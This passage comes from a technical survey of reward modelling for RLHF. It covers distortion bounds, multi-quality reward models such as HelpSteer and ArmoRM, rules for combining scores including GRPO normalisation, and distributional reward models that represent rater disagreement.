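| Unanimous | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Majority but not unanimous | 22.7% | 1.7% |
| All | 17.5% | 1.4% |

The first row suggests that violations of unanimity occur in real data, but not often. The improvement is harder to judge because the table counts mistakes on the same preferences the method was fitted to. With 768 features for 2,000 statements, the method could fit those preferences closely. A test on new topics would show whether the improvement generalizes.

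The total correction was only about 0.002, partly because the researchers required the preferred response to lead by just 0.00001. A larger required lead generally needs larger corrections.

### Distortion

Whether a rule satisfies an axiom does not determine how much harm it can do. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure that harm directly. A method's distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that the average benefit may be only a fifth of what was achievable.

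This makes average benefit the standard, which not everyone accepts. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites an argument for this standard by the economist John Harsanyi. He proved in 1955 that society must rank options by the sum of individual benefits if three conditions hold: individuals and society both choose consistently between gambles, society treats everyone alike, and society is indifferent whenever all individuals are. The theorem is about gambles, whereas raters choose between definite responses.

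Gölz and colleagues assume that benefits lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses with some randomness:

$$P(\text{a person picks } A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(\eta\,(u(A) - u(B))\big)$$

A larger η means that people more reliably pick what is better for them. To put the grant example on this scale, suppose mentioning the grant is worth 1 to the 20% and 0 to everyone else, while leaving it out is worth 0.1 to the 80% and 0 to the rest. The averages are 0.20 and 0.08, so the best answer, which mentions the grant, has 2.5 times the average value of the one that leaves it out. The last column gives a lower bound that Gölz and colleagues prove on the distortion of any method that gets one comparison per person.

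| η | Choices for mentioning the grant | Loss factor in this example | Lower limit on distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% | 1 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 53.1% | 1 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 41.5% | 2.5 | 5.00 |

The score does better here when people choose less reliably. At η = 1, someone with a lot at stake picks the better answer noticeably more often than someone with little at stake, so the vote shares contain some information about strength of preference. At η = 10, a person who gains 0.5 picks the better answer 99.3% of the time and a person who gains 1 picks it 99.995% of the time, so their votes are almost impossible to tell apart.

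For large η, the lower limit on distortion is about η/2. The Bradley–Terry score does worse. If the policy is free to give only the top-scoring response, the score's distortion is at least about η and at most a constant multiple of η².

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lower limit. It skips the score and trains a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If majority preferences form a cycle, the policy mixes responses. In the earlier example with three responses, it always gives A, which a majority prefers to each of the other two. In the grant example, with only two answers and η = 10, it also gives the majority's answer and loses the same factor of 2.5.

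The gap between RLHF and Nash learning is much larger when the policy must stay close to its starting point, as it does in practice. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with η, and can be unlimited if the choice of one response in a pair depends on the other. The guarantee for Nash learning stays at about η/2. A policy that can move only a limited distance must favour some responses over others, so the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order.

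In 2026, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, replied that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner", meaning that it does reasonably well at raising average benefit. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers, so the reply partly refines the earlier work. It analyses RLHF with reward clipping, which caps extreme scores so that no single one can dominate policy training. It also focuses on the mismatch between the responses that people compared and those that the model produced before RLHF. Developers can reduce this mismatch by collecting comparisons of that model's own responses.

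The reply concerns only the exponential result. The lower limit still holds because it applies to every method that uses one comparison per person. Both papers study worst cases, so neither shows how much benefit a deployed system loses.

### What more answers per person reveal

The lower limit holds only when each person gives one comparison, and a developer can collect more. The following example, adapted from Siththaranjan and colleagues, uses two populations.

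| | First half ranks | Second half ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | B, A, C | C, A, B |
| Population 2 | A, B, C | C, B, A |

In both populations, every pair splits 50–50, so a Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score. But everyone's second choice is A in the first population and B in the second. A developer who wanted a compromise would need to know which population they had.

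Asking people to pick the best of three would distinguish the two populations, because nobody in the first picks A and nobody in the second picks B. Two comparisons from the same person would also work, though the developer would need rater identifiers to link them. People who prefer B to A also prefer A to C in the first population, but prefer C to A in the second.

Halpern and colleagues review more general results of this kind. Two papers, one by Chidambaram and colleagues and one by Ge and colleagues, show that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify which types of rater exist and how common each is. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that asking people to pick the best of three options can reveal nearly everything about the mix of preferences where pairwise choices can't. All these results assume some structure in people's preferences, for example that each person's values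 are a weighted sum of known features.

Knowing the types lets a developer use standards other than the average. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's benefits ranks the first higher (for two people, 2 × 2 = 4 against 3 × 1 = 3). One comparison per person isn't enough to apply such a rule, because a 50–50 split may come from people who don't care or from two groups that care a great deal.

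Some developers already collect enough answers for this. The InstructGPT rankings provide more information than a best-of-three choice, but only if the developer stores each ranking whole instead of splitting it into unrelated pairs.

More answers don't necessarily show how much each person has at stake. If students always pick whatever is better for them, extra comparisons between answers with and without the grant would identify the 20% who want to hear about it, but wouldn't show that they gain ten times what the others lose. How consistently a person answers similar questions gives some indication, because people waver more when little is at stake. Halpern and colleagues add that response time can also indicate how strong a preference is, and software can record it without asking raters anything more.

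## Separate scores for separate qualities, and how they are recombined

A single score combines ratings from people who judged accuracy with ratings from people who judged courtesy. A developer who has ratings for each quality can instead train a reward model to predict them separately. In the household budget example, the blunt response A would score high on accuracy and low on courtesy, which shows that it only needs a better tone. But the developer must still decide how much each quality counts, because policy training has to favour some responses over others.

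### One output per quality

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets popularised scoring each quality separately. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), people rated responses on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward model works like an ordinary one, except that its last layer outputs five numbers instead of one.

The loss is the squared error of each prediction, added up over the qualities:

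$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k m_k\,(\hat r_k - r_k)^2$$

Here r̂ₖ is the predicted rating for quality k and rₖ is the actual one. The mask mₖ is 1 if someone rated that quality and 0 otherwise, so missing labels don't affect training.

The mask lets developers merge datasets that cover different qualities. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) merged eight datasets to train ArmoRM, a model with 19 outputs, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1 but kept similar qualities from different datasets separate. For example, the "correctness" ratings in the first HelpSteer dataset came from about 200 American raters, while the "truthfulness" ratings in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4. UltraFeedback was the largest of the eight datasets, so ArmoRM is only partly a model of human judgement.

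Masking missing labels gives wrong results if the blanks mean something. In the budget example, 32 of 100 raters ticked "rude" for response A and 68 left the box blank. If the developer masks the blanks, every remaining label is a tick, so the rudeness output learns to predict 1. If the developer counts the blanks as "no", the output learns to predict 0.32.

Reward models differ in how much of the network their outputs share. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the language model along with its five outputs, so ratings of one quality can improve the predictions of another. Wang, Xiong and colleagues froze a trained Bradley–Terry reward model and fitted only a new last layer. This takes little enough computation to run on an ordinary processor, but it amounts to 19 separate regressions on the same inputs. If the original model had discarded the information needed to judge courtesy, a new courtesy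 output could not recover it.

### Whether the qualities are distinct

Separate outputs are useful only if people rate the qualities differently. The table shows how closely the HelpSteer2 raters agreed on each quality after filtering, and how strongly each quality correlated with helpfulness in the first two datasets.

| Quality | Agreement between raters | Correlation, HelpSteer | Correlation, HelpSteer2 |
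|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Helpfulness and correctness ratings are almost the same in HelpSteer2, with a correlation of 0.94. That is higher than the correlation of roughly 0.92 that we should expect between the average helpfulness ratings of two separate groups of three people, given the agreement of 0.79 between individual raters. One likely reason is that the same people gave both ratings in one sitting, so their overall impression of a response could influence both.

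The correlations also depend on which responses are rated. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that correctness became a better predictor of helpfulness because newer language models rarely write incoherent answers, so answers now differ mainly in factual accuracy. If every response were accurate, differences in helpfulness would have to come from something else. A high correlation in one dataset doesn't show that a developer can permanently drop a quality.

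Verbosity is clearly distinct from helpfulness, since longer answers were hardly more helpful. A separate verbosity score can help a developer check whether a reward model is rewarding length.

To train a policy, the researchers combined three of the five outputs into a "goodness" score:

$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

They picked these weights because these weights best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench prompts, and they also used RewardBench to evaluate the reward model. The split between the first two weights hardly matters because, given the correlations above, the sum of those two terms correlates at about 0.98 with helpfulness alone. This fits the later result in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that models trained on all five ratings did about as well as models trained on helpfulness alone.

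### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights work poorly for a chatbot that answers all kinds of requests, because safety matters much more when someone asks about poisons than when they ask about fractions. ArmoRM therefore has a second, small network that takes the prompt as input and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1. The final score is the weighted sum of the 19 predicted ratings.

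Suppose response A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for courtesy, and response B scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the network gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 for a question about a budget, and courtesy the remaining 0.2, A wins by 0.78 to 0.50. If it gives accuracy a weight of 0.3, which might suit a letter of condolence, B wins by 0.75 to 0.48. A wins whenever the weight on accuracy is above about 0.55.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the weights on pairwise comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. The weights depend on the prompt but not on the rater, so this step pools disagreement between raters, as standard reward modelling does. The separate outputs preserve people's judgements of each quality, but the network that combines them learns a single compromise between raters' priorities for each prompt.

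The researchers found that most of the 19 outputs rose with verbosity. Because the weights that combine the outputs can't be negative, this would carry over into the final score. They therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity output from each of the others, chosen to make its correlation with verbosity zero on a reference dataset. This correction treats the whole correlation as bias, so it removes any reward for extra detail that readers wanted as well as any reward for padding.

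On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0%, compared with 83.6% for the Bradley–Terry model it was built on and 89.3% for a HelpSteer2 model with over 40 times as many parameters. Most of the gain over the Bradley–Terry model came from reasoning and difficult chat prompts, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. The researchers did not test the 19 outputs with fixed weights, and they trained the weights on ten preference datasets, including one with 80,000 pairs about mathematical reasoning, so the gain could come from the separate qualities, the changing weights or the additional data.

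*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that learned weights may not add much. Its model was trained on ArmoRM's 569,000 examples with the same frozen network. It generates many possible sets of 19 ratings for a response, then takes a plain average over the sets and the qualities. The paper reports that this model matches or beats ArmoRM, but the two models also predict the ratings in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

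*reward-lens* (2026) located the layer at which half of the final score difference between two responses had appeared, in both ArmoRM and a single-score model. In the single-score model, this happened about 90% of the way through the network for every quality tested. In ArmoRM it happened earlier on average and varied much more from pair to pair. The paper attributes this to ArmoRM's separate outputs and changing weights. But ArmoRM's layers were trained for a single score and then frozen, so the separate outputs can only have changed how the last step uses their output. The two models also had different training data.

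### A separate model for harm

Some developers train a separate model for a quality they want to treat as a limit. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on judgements of harm. Raters said which of two responses was more harmful and whether each was safe.

The second question is necessary because comparisons can't fix a zero point, so a rule such as "keep the cost below zero" would mean nothing. The safe and unsafe labels supply the missing zero. Write c for the cost, y₁ for the more harmful response and y₂ for the other, and let s be +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The loss is

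$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(c(y_1)-c(y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1\,c(y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2\,c(y_2)\big)$$

Suppose y₁ is unsafe and y₂ is safe. The first term is 0.13 whether their costs are 3 and 1 or 1 and −1, because the difference is the same. The full loss is 1.49 for the first pair and 0.75 for the second, so training moves towards positive costs for unsafe responses and negative costs for safe ones.

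Raters may draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places, and the cost model pools their labels as an ordinary reward model does. If nothing else affects the score, a response gets a positive cost when 60% of raters call it unsafe and a negative cost when 40% do.

### Yes-or-no principles

A fixed list of outputs can't include a quality its designers didn't think of. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead took their qualities from raters' written comments in the third HelpSteer dataset, which has up to three comments per response.

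A language model read each comment and extracted principles that the response did or didn't satisfy, such as "clarity: yes" or "includes inline comments: no". It had to quote the words that supported each principle, and the researchers discarded principles whose quotation didn't match the comment. They also dropped the 14% of principles that a response only partly satisfied, because words such as "slightly" mean different things to different people. Three volunteers checked 126 of the results, and a majority supported the extracted principle 89% of the time.

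The researchers then applied a far stricter filter, keeping a principle only if every other rater of the response had mentioned something very similar. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. They wanted to remove one person's subjective opinions, but the filter also removes most minority concerns. If 32% of people would call response A rude, the chance that three raters all mention it is only 3%.

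The reward model receives a prompt, a response and one principle, and predicts "yes" or "no" for whether the response satisfies the principle. The reward is the logarithm of the odds of "yes", so a 90% probability of "yes" gives a reward of 2.20. Because the principle is part of the input, the model doesn't need a separate output for each of the 1,414 principles in the data, and users can write new principles.

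The researchers compared this model with a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses, and tested two simpler versions. Both benchmarks mostly measure whether a reward model recognises correct answers.

| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Trained only on "helpfulness" | 79.9% | 71.4% |
| Trained on many principles, tested only on accuracy | 81.9% | 70.9% |
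| Trained on many principles, tested on one suited to the task | 83.6% | 76.3% |

On JudgeBench, most of the gain came from giving the model a principle suited to each type of task. The researchers chose those principles, so their model had information that the Bradley–Terry model didn't. On RM-Bench, training on many principles also helped when the model was asked about only one.

They built a third benchmark, PrincipleBench, with 487 pairs in which one response satisfied a given principle and the other did not. The new model chose correctly 91.6% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, which was not given the principle, scored 89.5%. The response that people preferred overall was nearly always the one that was clearer, more accurate or less repetitive, so a general score was almost enough to identify the correct response. This is further evidence that good qualities tend to occur together.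 However, the benchmark includes only principles on which all three raters agreed, and most of them concern obvious faults such as missing information. It has few cases like the budget example, where each response is better in a different way.

The researchers then used a slower version of their model, which reasons before it answers, to train Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B's score on the Arena Hard benchmark rose from 44.0% to 55.6%, compared with 47.5% after training with the Bradley–Terry model. The two reward models differ in their ability to reason as well as in their use of principles, so either difference could explain the gap.

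### Judging by a stated criterion

A model that is given a criterion may still judge responses on overall quality instead. The slower model did best on the two correctness benchmarks but scored only 83.8% on PrincipleBench, below the Bradley–Terry model. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason keep checking for correctness even when the criterion is something else.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built a dataset to test this. Each prompt has two responses and two criteria, and the better response depends on the criterion, so a model that ignores the criterion can't do better than chance. For an essay on pineapple pizza, one criterion is coverage of nutritional and historical facts and the other is coverage of the effect on the food industry.

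A reward model based on Mistral-7B was right 51% of the time without the criterion and 87% of the time with it. A version fine-tuned on similar examples reached 98.5% with the criterion. People agreed with the labels in 97 of 100 cases. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the dataset and the researchers avoided ambiguous cases, so real criteria such as "be tactful" are probably harder to apply.

The researchers also tried criteria that contradict normal preferences, telling models that they wanted bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction would disagree with people's recorded choices most of the time. On real chatbot conversations, the original Mistral model still agreed with those choices 65% of the time and the fine-tuned version 52%. GPT-4 Turbo followed the instruction better, agreeing 39% of the time. Developers should therefore check that a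 reward model's judgment changes when the criterion does.

A reward model that judges perfectly under each criterion can still be wrong about how likely each criterion is to apply. Pitis and colleagues prove that the total error is at most the sum of the error in judging under each criterion and the error in estimating how likely each criterion is. Suppose response A is ahead of response B by 2 on accuracy and behind by 3 on courtesy, and people care about accuracy 60% of the time and courtesy the other 40%. A's average lead is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. If the model judges both qualities perfectly but estimates that people care about accuracy 80% of the time, it wrongly gives A a lead of 1.

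### Rules for recombining the scores

Scalarisation, which combines several scores into one number, usually means a weighted sum. Developers often set the weights by trial and error. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Reward Design for Enhancing Reasoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added scores for accuracy, format, reasoning steps and similarity to a reference answer, and subtracted a penalty for repetition. With the fullest set of evaluators, a very small language model solved 30% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 20% after ordinary training. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, every version tried did worse than ordinary training. The paper did not compare different weights, so it is unclear whether the ones it used were good.

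Some compromises are out of reach for any weighted sum. Suppose a developer can choose among three policies, with scores for accuracy and courtesy.

| Policy | Accuracy | Courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1 |
| R | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If accuracy has weight w and courtesy has weight 1 − w, P scores w, Q scores 1 − w and R always scores 0.45. At least one of P and Q must score 0.5 or more, so R never wins. If R scored 0.55 on both qualities, it would win for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

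Taking the minimum of the two scores gives 0 for P, 0 for Q and 0.45 for R, so R wins. This rule suits cases where a failure in one quality makes the response useless. But it gives no credit for improving the better quality, and it requires a given score to mean the same thing on both scales. If the courtesy raters are lenient and the accuracy raters are strict, the minimum is nearly always the accuracy score.

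A threshold also selects R. If the developer requires a courtesy score of at least 0.4 and then picks the most accurate policy that qualifies, P fails the threshold and R beats Q. A threshold doesn't require the two scales to match, but it needs a meaningful cut-off, such as the zero point of the cost model.

The answer changes if the developer can mix policies. Choosing P or Q by coin toss for each user gives average scores of 0.5 for accuracy and 0.5 for courtesy, both higher than R's. The coin toss therefore ranks above R if the developer takes the minimum of the average scores, even though every answer scores zero on one of the two qualities. A developer who wants every answer to be acceptable has to take the minimum for each response before averaging.

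A constraint on averages has the same problem. Suppose the developer wants the highest accuracy with an average courtesy of at least 0.4. The usual method is to introduce a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight that training adjusts by itself, and to maximise

$$\text{accuracy} + \lambda\,(\text{courtesy} - 0.4)$$

Training raises λ when average courtesy is below 0.4 and lowers it when average courtesy is above 0.4. The best policy is P when λ is below 1 and Q when λ is above 1. At λ = 1, P and Q tie at 0.6, while R scores 0.5. The best solution is to use P for 60% of answers and Q for 40%. For any given λ, the objective is still a weighted sum, so it never selects R.

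Safe RLHF uses a multiplier of this kind to keep the average cost, its measure of harmfulness, below a limit. Training finds the weight that meets the limit, so developers don't have to guess how many points of helpfulness to deduct for an unsafe answer. However, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, so safe answers can offset a very harmful one. Filtering out responses with a positive cost would prevent this.

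### Letting users set the balance

Developers can also let users choose the weights. The system can write several candidate responses, score each one once on every quality, and then use each user's weights to choose among them, with no further training. This works only if the candidates differ in the qualities that users care about.

People want some qualities at a certain level rather than as high as possible. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the HelpSteer2 ratings as adjustable targets and picks the response whose predicted ratings are closest to the requested ones. A user who wants a short, simple answer can then ask for low verbosity and complexity, a preference that a weighted sum with positive weights can't express.

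Wang, Dong and colleagues trained a policy to follow such requests directly. Their reward model rated a large set of example answers, and the policy learned to write each answer from its prompt and ratings. At test time they asked for the top level of helpfulness, correctness and coherence but the middle level of complexity and verbosity, because asking for the top level of everything gave worse answers. The policy scored 8.28 out of 10 on one benchmark, slightly above the 8.13 of a policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the goodness score. It did worse than that policy on two other benchmarks, so its adjustable levels are a better reason to use the method than its average quality.

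### Normalising each score before adding

Reinforcement learning can process a summed reward in a way that erases differences the separate scores had preserved. Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt and the reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of each response.

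*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that summing several rewards into one score can produce the same advantages from different combinations of rewards. For example, two responses might each be scored 0 or 1 for accuracy and 0 or 1 for politeness. If the first response earns neither reward and the second earns only the one for politeness, the sums are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second response earns both rewards, the sums are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same. Training therefore encourages an accurate and polite response no more strongly than one that is only polite.

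One proposed method normalises each reward within the group before adding the results. Earning both rewards then gives an advantage of 1.41, and earning one gives 0.71. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

The table applies both methods to a group of four answers, before the final rescaling.

| Answer | Accurate | Polite | Advantage from the sum | Advantage with separate normalising |
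|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Second and third | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

Summing the rewards makes accuracy and politeness interchangeable. Normalising them separately gives accuracy more credit because only one answer in the group was accurate. This effectively gives each reward a weight that nobody chose and that changes as the policy improves. The weight is smallest when half the answers earn the reward and grows when nearly all or nearly none do.

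The method doesn't distinguish every combination of rewards. In an example from Liu, Dong and colleagues, two responses earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. With equal weights, all three get an advantage of zero, because the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel out, although Liu, Dong and colleagues say the advantages would not be zero.

The researchers trained small language models to call software tools, solve maths problems and write code. In the maths experiments, they trained three models to answer correctly within a length limit and tested each on five benchmarks. Normalising the rewards separately gave higher accuracy than GRPO in ten of the 15 comparisons, lower accuracy in four and the same in one. It produced fewer overlong answers in all 15. The paper's claim that the method consistently outperforms GRPO is therefore too strong for accuracy.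 It is also slightly too strong for length, because in the coding experiment with two rewards the method gave marginally more overlong answers than GRPO on two of the four benchmarks.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation is a simpler fix that also distinguishes one reward from two. In the tool-calling experiment, the model trained this way never learned the required format, while the model trained by normalising each reward separately used it correctly 81% of the time.

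The experiments also show why weights on rewards can fail to reflect a developer's priorities. Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, so the models learned to be short first and their accuracy fell. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often answers were too long. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. When each reward was normalised separately, this condition raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a hard competition benchmark from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A developer who trains for accuracy and courtesy could face the same problem, because a polite tone is easier to learn than accurate arithmetic. The equivalent fix would be to reward courtesy only in accurate answers.

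Other researchers have already adopted the method. *APE* (2026) uses it to improve prompts for image generation, with an AI judge that scores several points separately. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that searches for information.

The original experiments only used rewards from programs that checked the answers, but predictions of human ratings are noisy. If two answers have predicted courtesy scores of 0.50 and 0.51, normalising courtesy separately turns them into −0.71 and 0.71, the same scores they would get if one were completely rude and the other perfectly polite. If the scores for all qualities were summed before normalising, a large difference in accuracy would usually outweigh such a small gap. A developer who uses the method with human ratings should therefore set a minimum spread below which a quality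 doesn't count.

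## Reward models that represent groups or distributions of opinion

A reward model with separate scores for accuracy and courtesy still combines different people's ratings of each quality. If half the raters find the blunt budget answer very rude and the other half find it perfectly polite, its courtesy score ends up in the middle, as it would if everyone found it slightly rude. Some reward models preserve this disagreement by predicting a distribution of possible scores for each response. Others keep several complete reward functions, each representing a person, a group or a point of view.

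### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that a single score follows the Borda count, also proposed distributional preference learning. It trains a reward model on ordinary comparisons, but the model outputs a distribution of scores for each response. The distribution is meant to show how the response's value varies with hidden context, such as who is judging it.

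In the mean-and-variance version, each response gets a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If a rater prefers A to B, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The 60–40 split in the budget example fits a lead of 0.36 if both standard deviations are 1, and a lead of 1.07 if both are 3. One pair therefore can't show how wide the spreads are. The model has to learn this from other comparisons, because a response with a wide spread loses to weak responses and beats strong ones more often than its mean suggests.

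The categorical version uses a fixed row of evenly spaced scores, u₁ to uₙ, and predicts a probability for each. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_i(A)\,p_j(B)\,w_{ij}$$

Here w is 1 if A's score is higher than B's, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives A a 60% chance of scoring 2 and a 40% chance of scoring 0, and gives B a 100% chance of scoring 1. It then predicts that A wins 60% of the time. A also has the higher mean, 1.2 against 1, but B is better in the worst case.

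Both versions draw the two scores independently, even though the same person judges both responses. Suppose half the raters value A at 10 and B at 9, and the other half value A at 0 and B at −1. Everyone prefers A, but A would win only 75% of independent draws. To fit the unanimous votes, training has to shrink the spread of each score, so the model misses disagreement that affects both responses equally.

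To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average variance within responses}}$$

An r² near 1 means the responses explain most of the variation in scores, and an r² near 0 means hidden context does. In the categorical example, r² is only 0.02 because the means differ very little and A's spread is wide.

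### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using each half separately and then both together. For the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the pooled data. For the categorical version, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture, since r² was lowest on the pooled data. However, their values differ so much on the same data that r² is only useful for comparing datasets under one version.

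The researchers then took prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, each paired with one safe and one unsafe response, and counted how often each reward model scored the unsafe one higher. They also measured how often each model's rankings matched human ratings of helpfulness on ordinary prompts. "Low quantile" means the model ranked responses by the 1st percentile of their predicted score distributions.

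| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the unsafe answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Pooled | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, low quantile | Pooled | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Pooled | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, low quantile | Pooled | 13.4% | 66.2% |

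Predicting a spread of scores didn't make the reward model safer on its own. Both distributional models preferred the unsafe answer more often than the standard model did, until the researchers made them risk-averse by judging each answer on a low quantile of its predicted scores. An unsafe answer can score high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness, which gives it a wide spread and so a low score at that quantile. A standard model doesn't predict a spread, so it can't use this method.

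Risk aversion didn't reduce the categorical model's accuracy on harmless prompts, though that model was already two points less accurate than the standard one. The mean-and-variance model became two points less accurate when it was made risk-averse, so Siththaranjan and colleagues' claim that risk aversion didn't reduce accuracy on these prompts holds only for the categorical model. The test also measured only which answers the reward models scored higher, so it doesn't show how a policy trained on them would behave.

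Risk aversion protects people who would be badly harmed by a response, but it can hurt those who would benefit greatly. In the college-grant example, a response that mentions the grant scores −1 for 80% of students and 10 for the other 20%. The bottom 1% of that distribution is −1, so a risk-averse model ranks this response below one that omits the grant and scores 0 for everyone.

### Spreads with several peaks

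A bell curve has one peak, so it can't represent the ratings of a response that some people love and others hate. Such splits are common. Wang, He and colleagues found in *Diffusion Reward Models* that 24% of the responses in HelpSteer2 received both low and high helpfulness ratings.

Their model uses a method from image generators. A small network is trained to predict the random noise added to a response's ratings, given a language model's internal representation of the prompt and response. To score a new response, the network starts with pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which produces one plausible set of ratings. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 sets, whose distribution can have any number of peaks.

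The model averaged 66.2% on five benchmarks, compared with 64.3% for the single-score model whose frozen network it reuses and 66.1% for a model that predicts only a mean and variance. Benchmark accuracy is therefore weak evidence in favor of the more flexible distribution.

Wang, He and colleagues also compared the predicted distributions with the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, which run from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, the predicted ratings would have to move 0.80 points on average to match the human ones, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the same overall distribution for every response. For correctness, the figures were 0.85 and 1.02, but the baseline did better on the two other measures of fit. The comparison didn't include a model that predicts one bell curve for each response, so it doesn't show that allowing more than one peak helps.

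The peaks carry some information about disagreement. The model gave several peaks to 63% of the responses with both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also to 38% of the responses whose ratings differed by at most one point. Each response had only a few raters, so a larger population might disagree about some of the latter, but the peaks can't be taken as evidence of distinct groups.

Risk aversion helped much less here than in the helpfulness and harmlessness test. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean improved the choice of the best response by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. This penalty was milder than using a 1% quantile, and most of the benchmark questions weren't designed to make two criteria conflict.

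The spread was more useful for deciding when not to trust the model. On one benchmark, leaving out the 30% of decisions where the responses' distributions overlapped most raised accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 points. The spread could help in this way without representing disagreement between people, since the overlap could also reflect the model's own uncertainty.

### Disagreement and scarce data

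A wide spread of predicted scores may mean that people disagree or that the model was trained on too few similar examples. More data reduces only the second kind of uncertainty. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed their method to represent disagreement, and say that its predictions needn't narrow to a single score even with unlimited data.

A common way to estimate uncertainty from scarce data is to train several reward models and compare their scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several rules for combining these scores are versions of one formula. If β again sets how hard policy training pushes towards high scores, the cautious score is

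$$\tilde r = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta r}\big]$$

where the average is over the models' scores. Suppose eight of ten models score a response at 1 and two score it at −1. The formula gives 0.18 at β = 1 and −0.84 at β = 10. It approaches the mean, 0.6, when β is close to zero and the lowest score, −1, when β is very large. A popular shortcut subtracts β/2 times the variance from the mean, which is exact for a bell curve. At β = 10 the shortcut gives −2.6 here, far below the lowest score that any of the models gave.

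A developer can separate disagreement among people from the model's own uncertainty by training several distributional models. If three models give a response means of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, each with a standard deviation of 2, they all predict that people are divided. If they give means of −1, 1 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, they all predict that people think alike, but they differ on what people think. More ratings would help in the second case. The method can fail if all the models make the same mistake. Hahami and colleagues also calculate that the variance estimated across five models is typically off by about 71%.

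Using the same penalty for scarce data and for disagreement would be a mistake. Lowering a score because data is scarce makes it harder for the policy to exploit the reward model's errors, but lowering it because people disagree is a value judgement that favours those who dislike the response over those who like it.

### Keeping several reward functions

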